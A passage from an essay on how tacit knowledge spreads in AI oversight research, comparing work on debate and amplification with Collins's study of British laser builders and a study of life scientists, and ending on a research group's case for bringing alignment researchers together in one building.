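Debate resembles the laser in some respects. Barnes and her colleagues learned from long practice which tricks work on a judge, and some of that knowledge would be hard to write down. But they published their rules, and a programmer can put those into code without visiting anyone. It is harder to know whether the copy works. A physicist can see whether a laser produces a beam, but when a debate experiment gives poor results, the method may be bad or the researchers may have left out something important, and they often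 can't tell which from the results. Guan and Hou's attempt to train debaters is an example.

Collins's findings also help explain the debate work at Anthropic. The researchers who ran debate experiments there and at New York University had not worked on debate at OpenAI, but they got comments on their drafts from people who had. Such exchanges are equivalent to the visits and telephone calls through which most of the British physicists learned to build a laser.

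The lesson from the study of life scientists is less certain. What happened to debate after 2020 partly resembles its findings, since the original group published less while newcomers from language research brought their own questions and their own design. But Irving was still working on debate, and nobody seems to have been waiting for him to stop. Amplification is a better match because Christiano did give it up, but no newcomers took his place. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, where American medical institutions alone employ more than 200,000 faculty members. AI oversight was a small field in 2021 and may not have had enough outsiders for anyone to step in.

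The founders of Resolution seem to agree with Collins about the value of contact. They argue that people acquire research judgement through long experience and close mentoring. They also worry that if groups at separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months, they will get very few rounds of exchange before superintelligence arrives. This is one reason Resolution wants many kinds of alignment researcher in one building. The British laser builders show why distance can matter even when everything is open. Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven laboratories, eight had not heard of each other's interest in the laser. Collins told them about each other in his interviews, but none made a new contact as a result.
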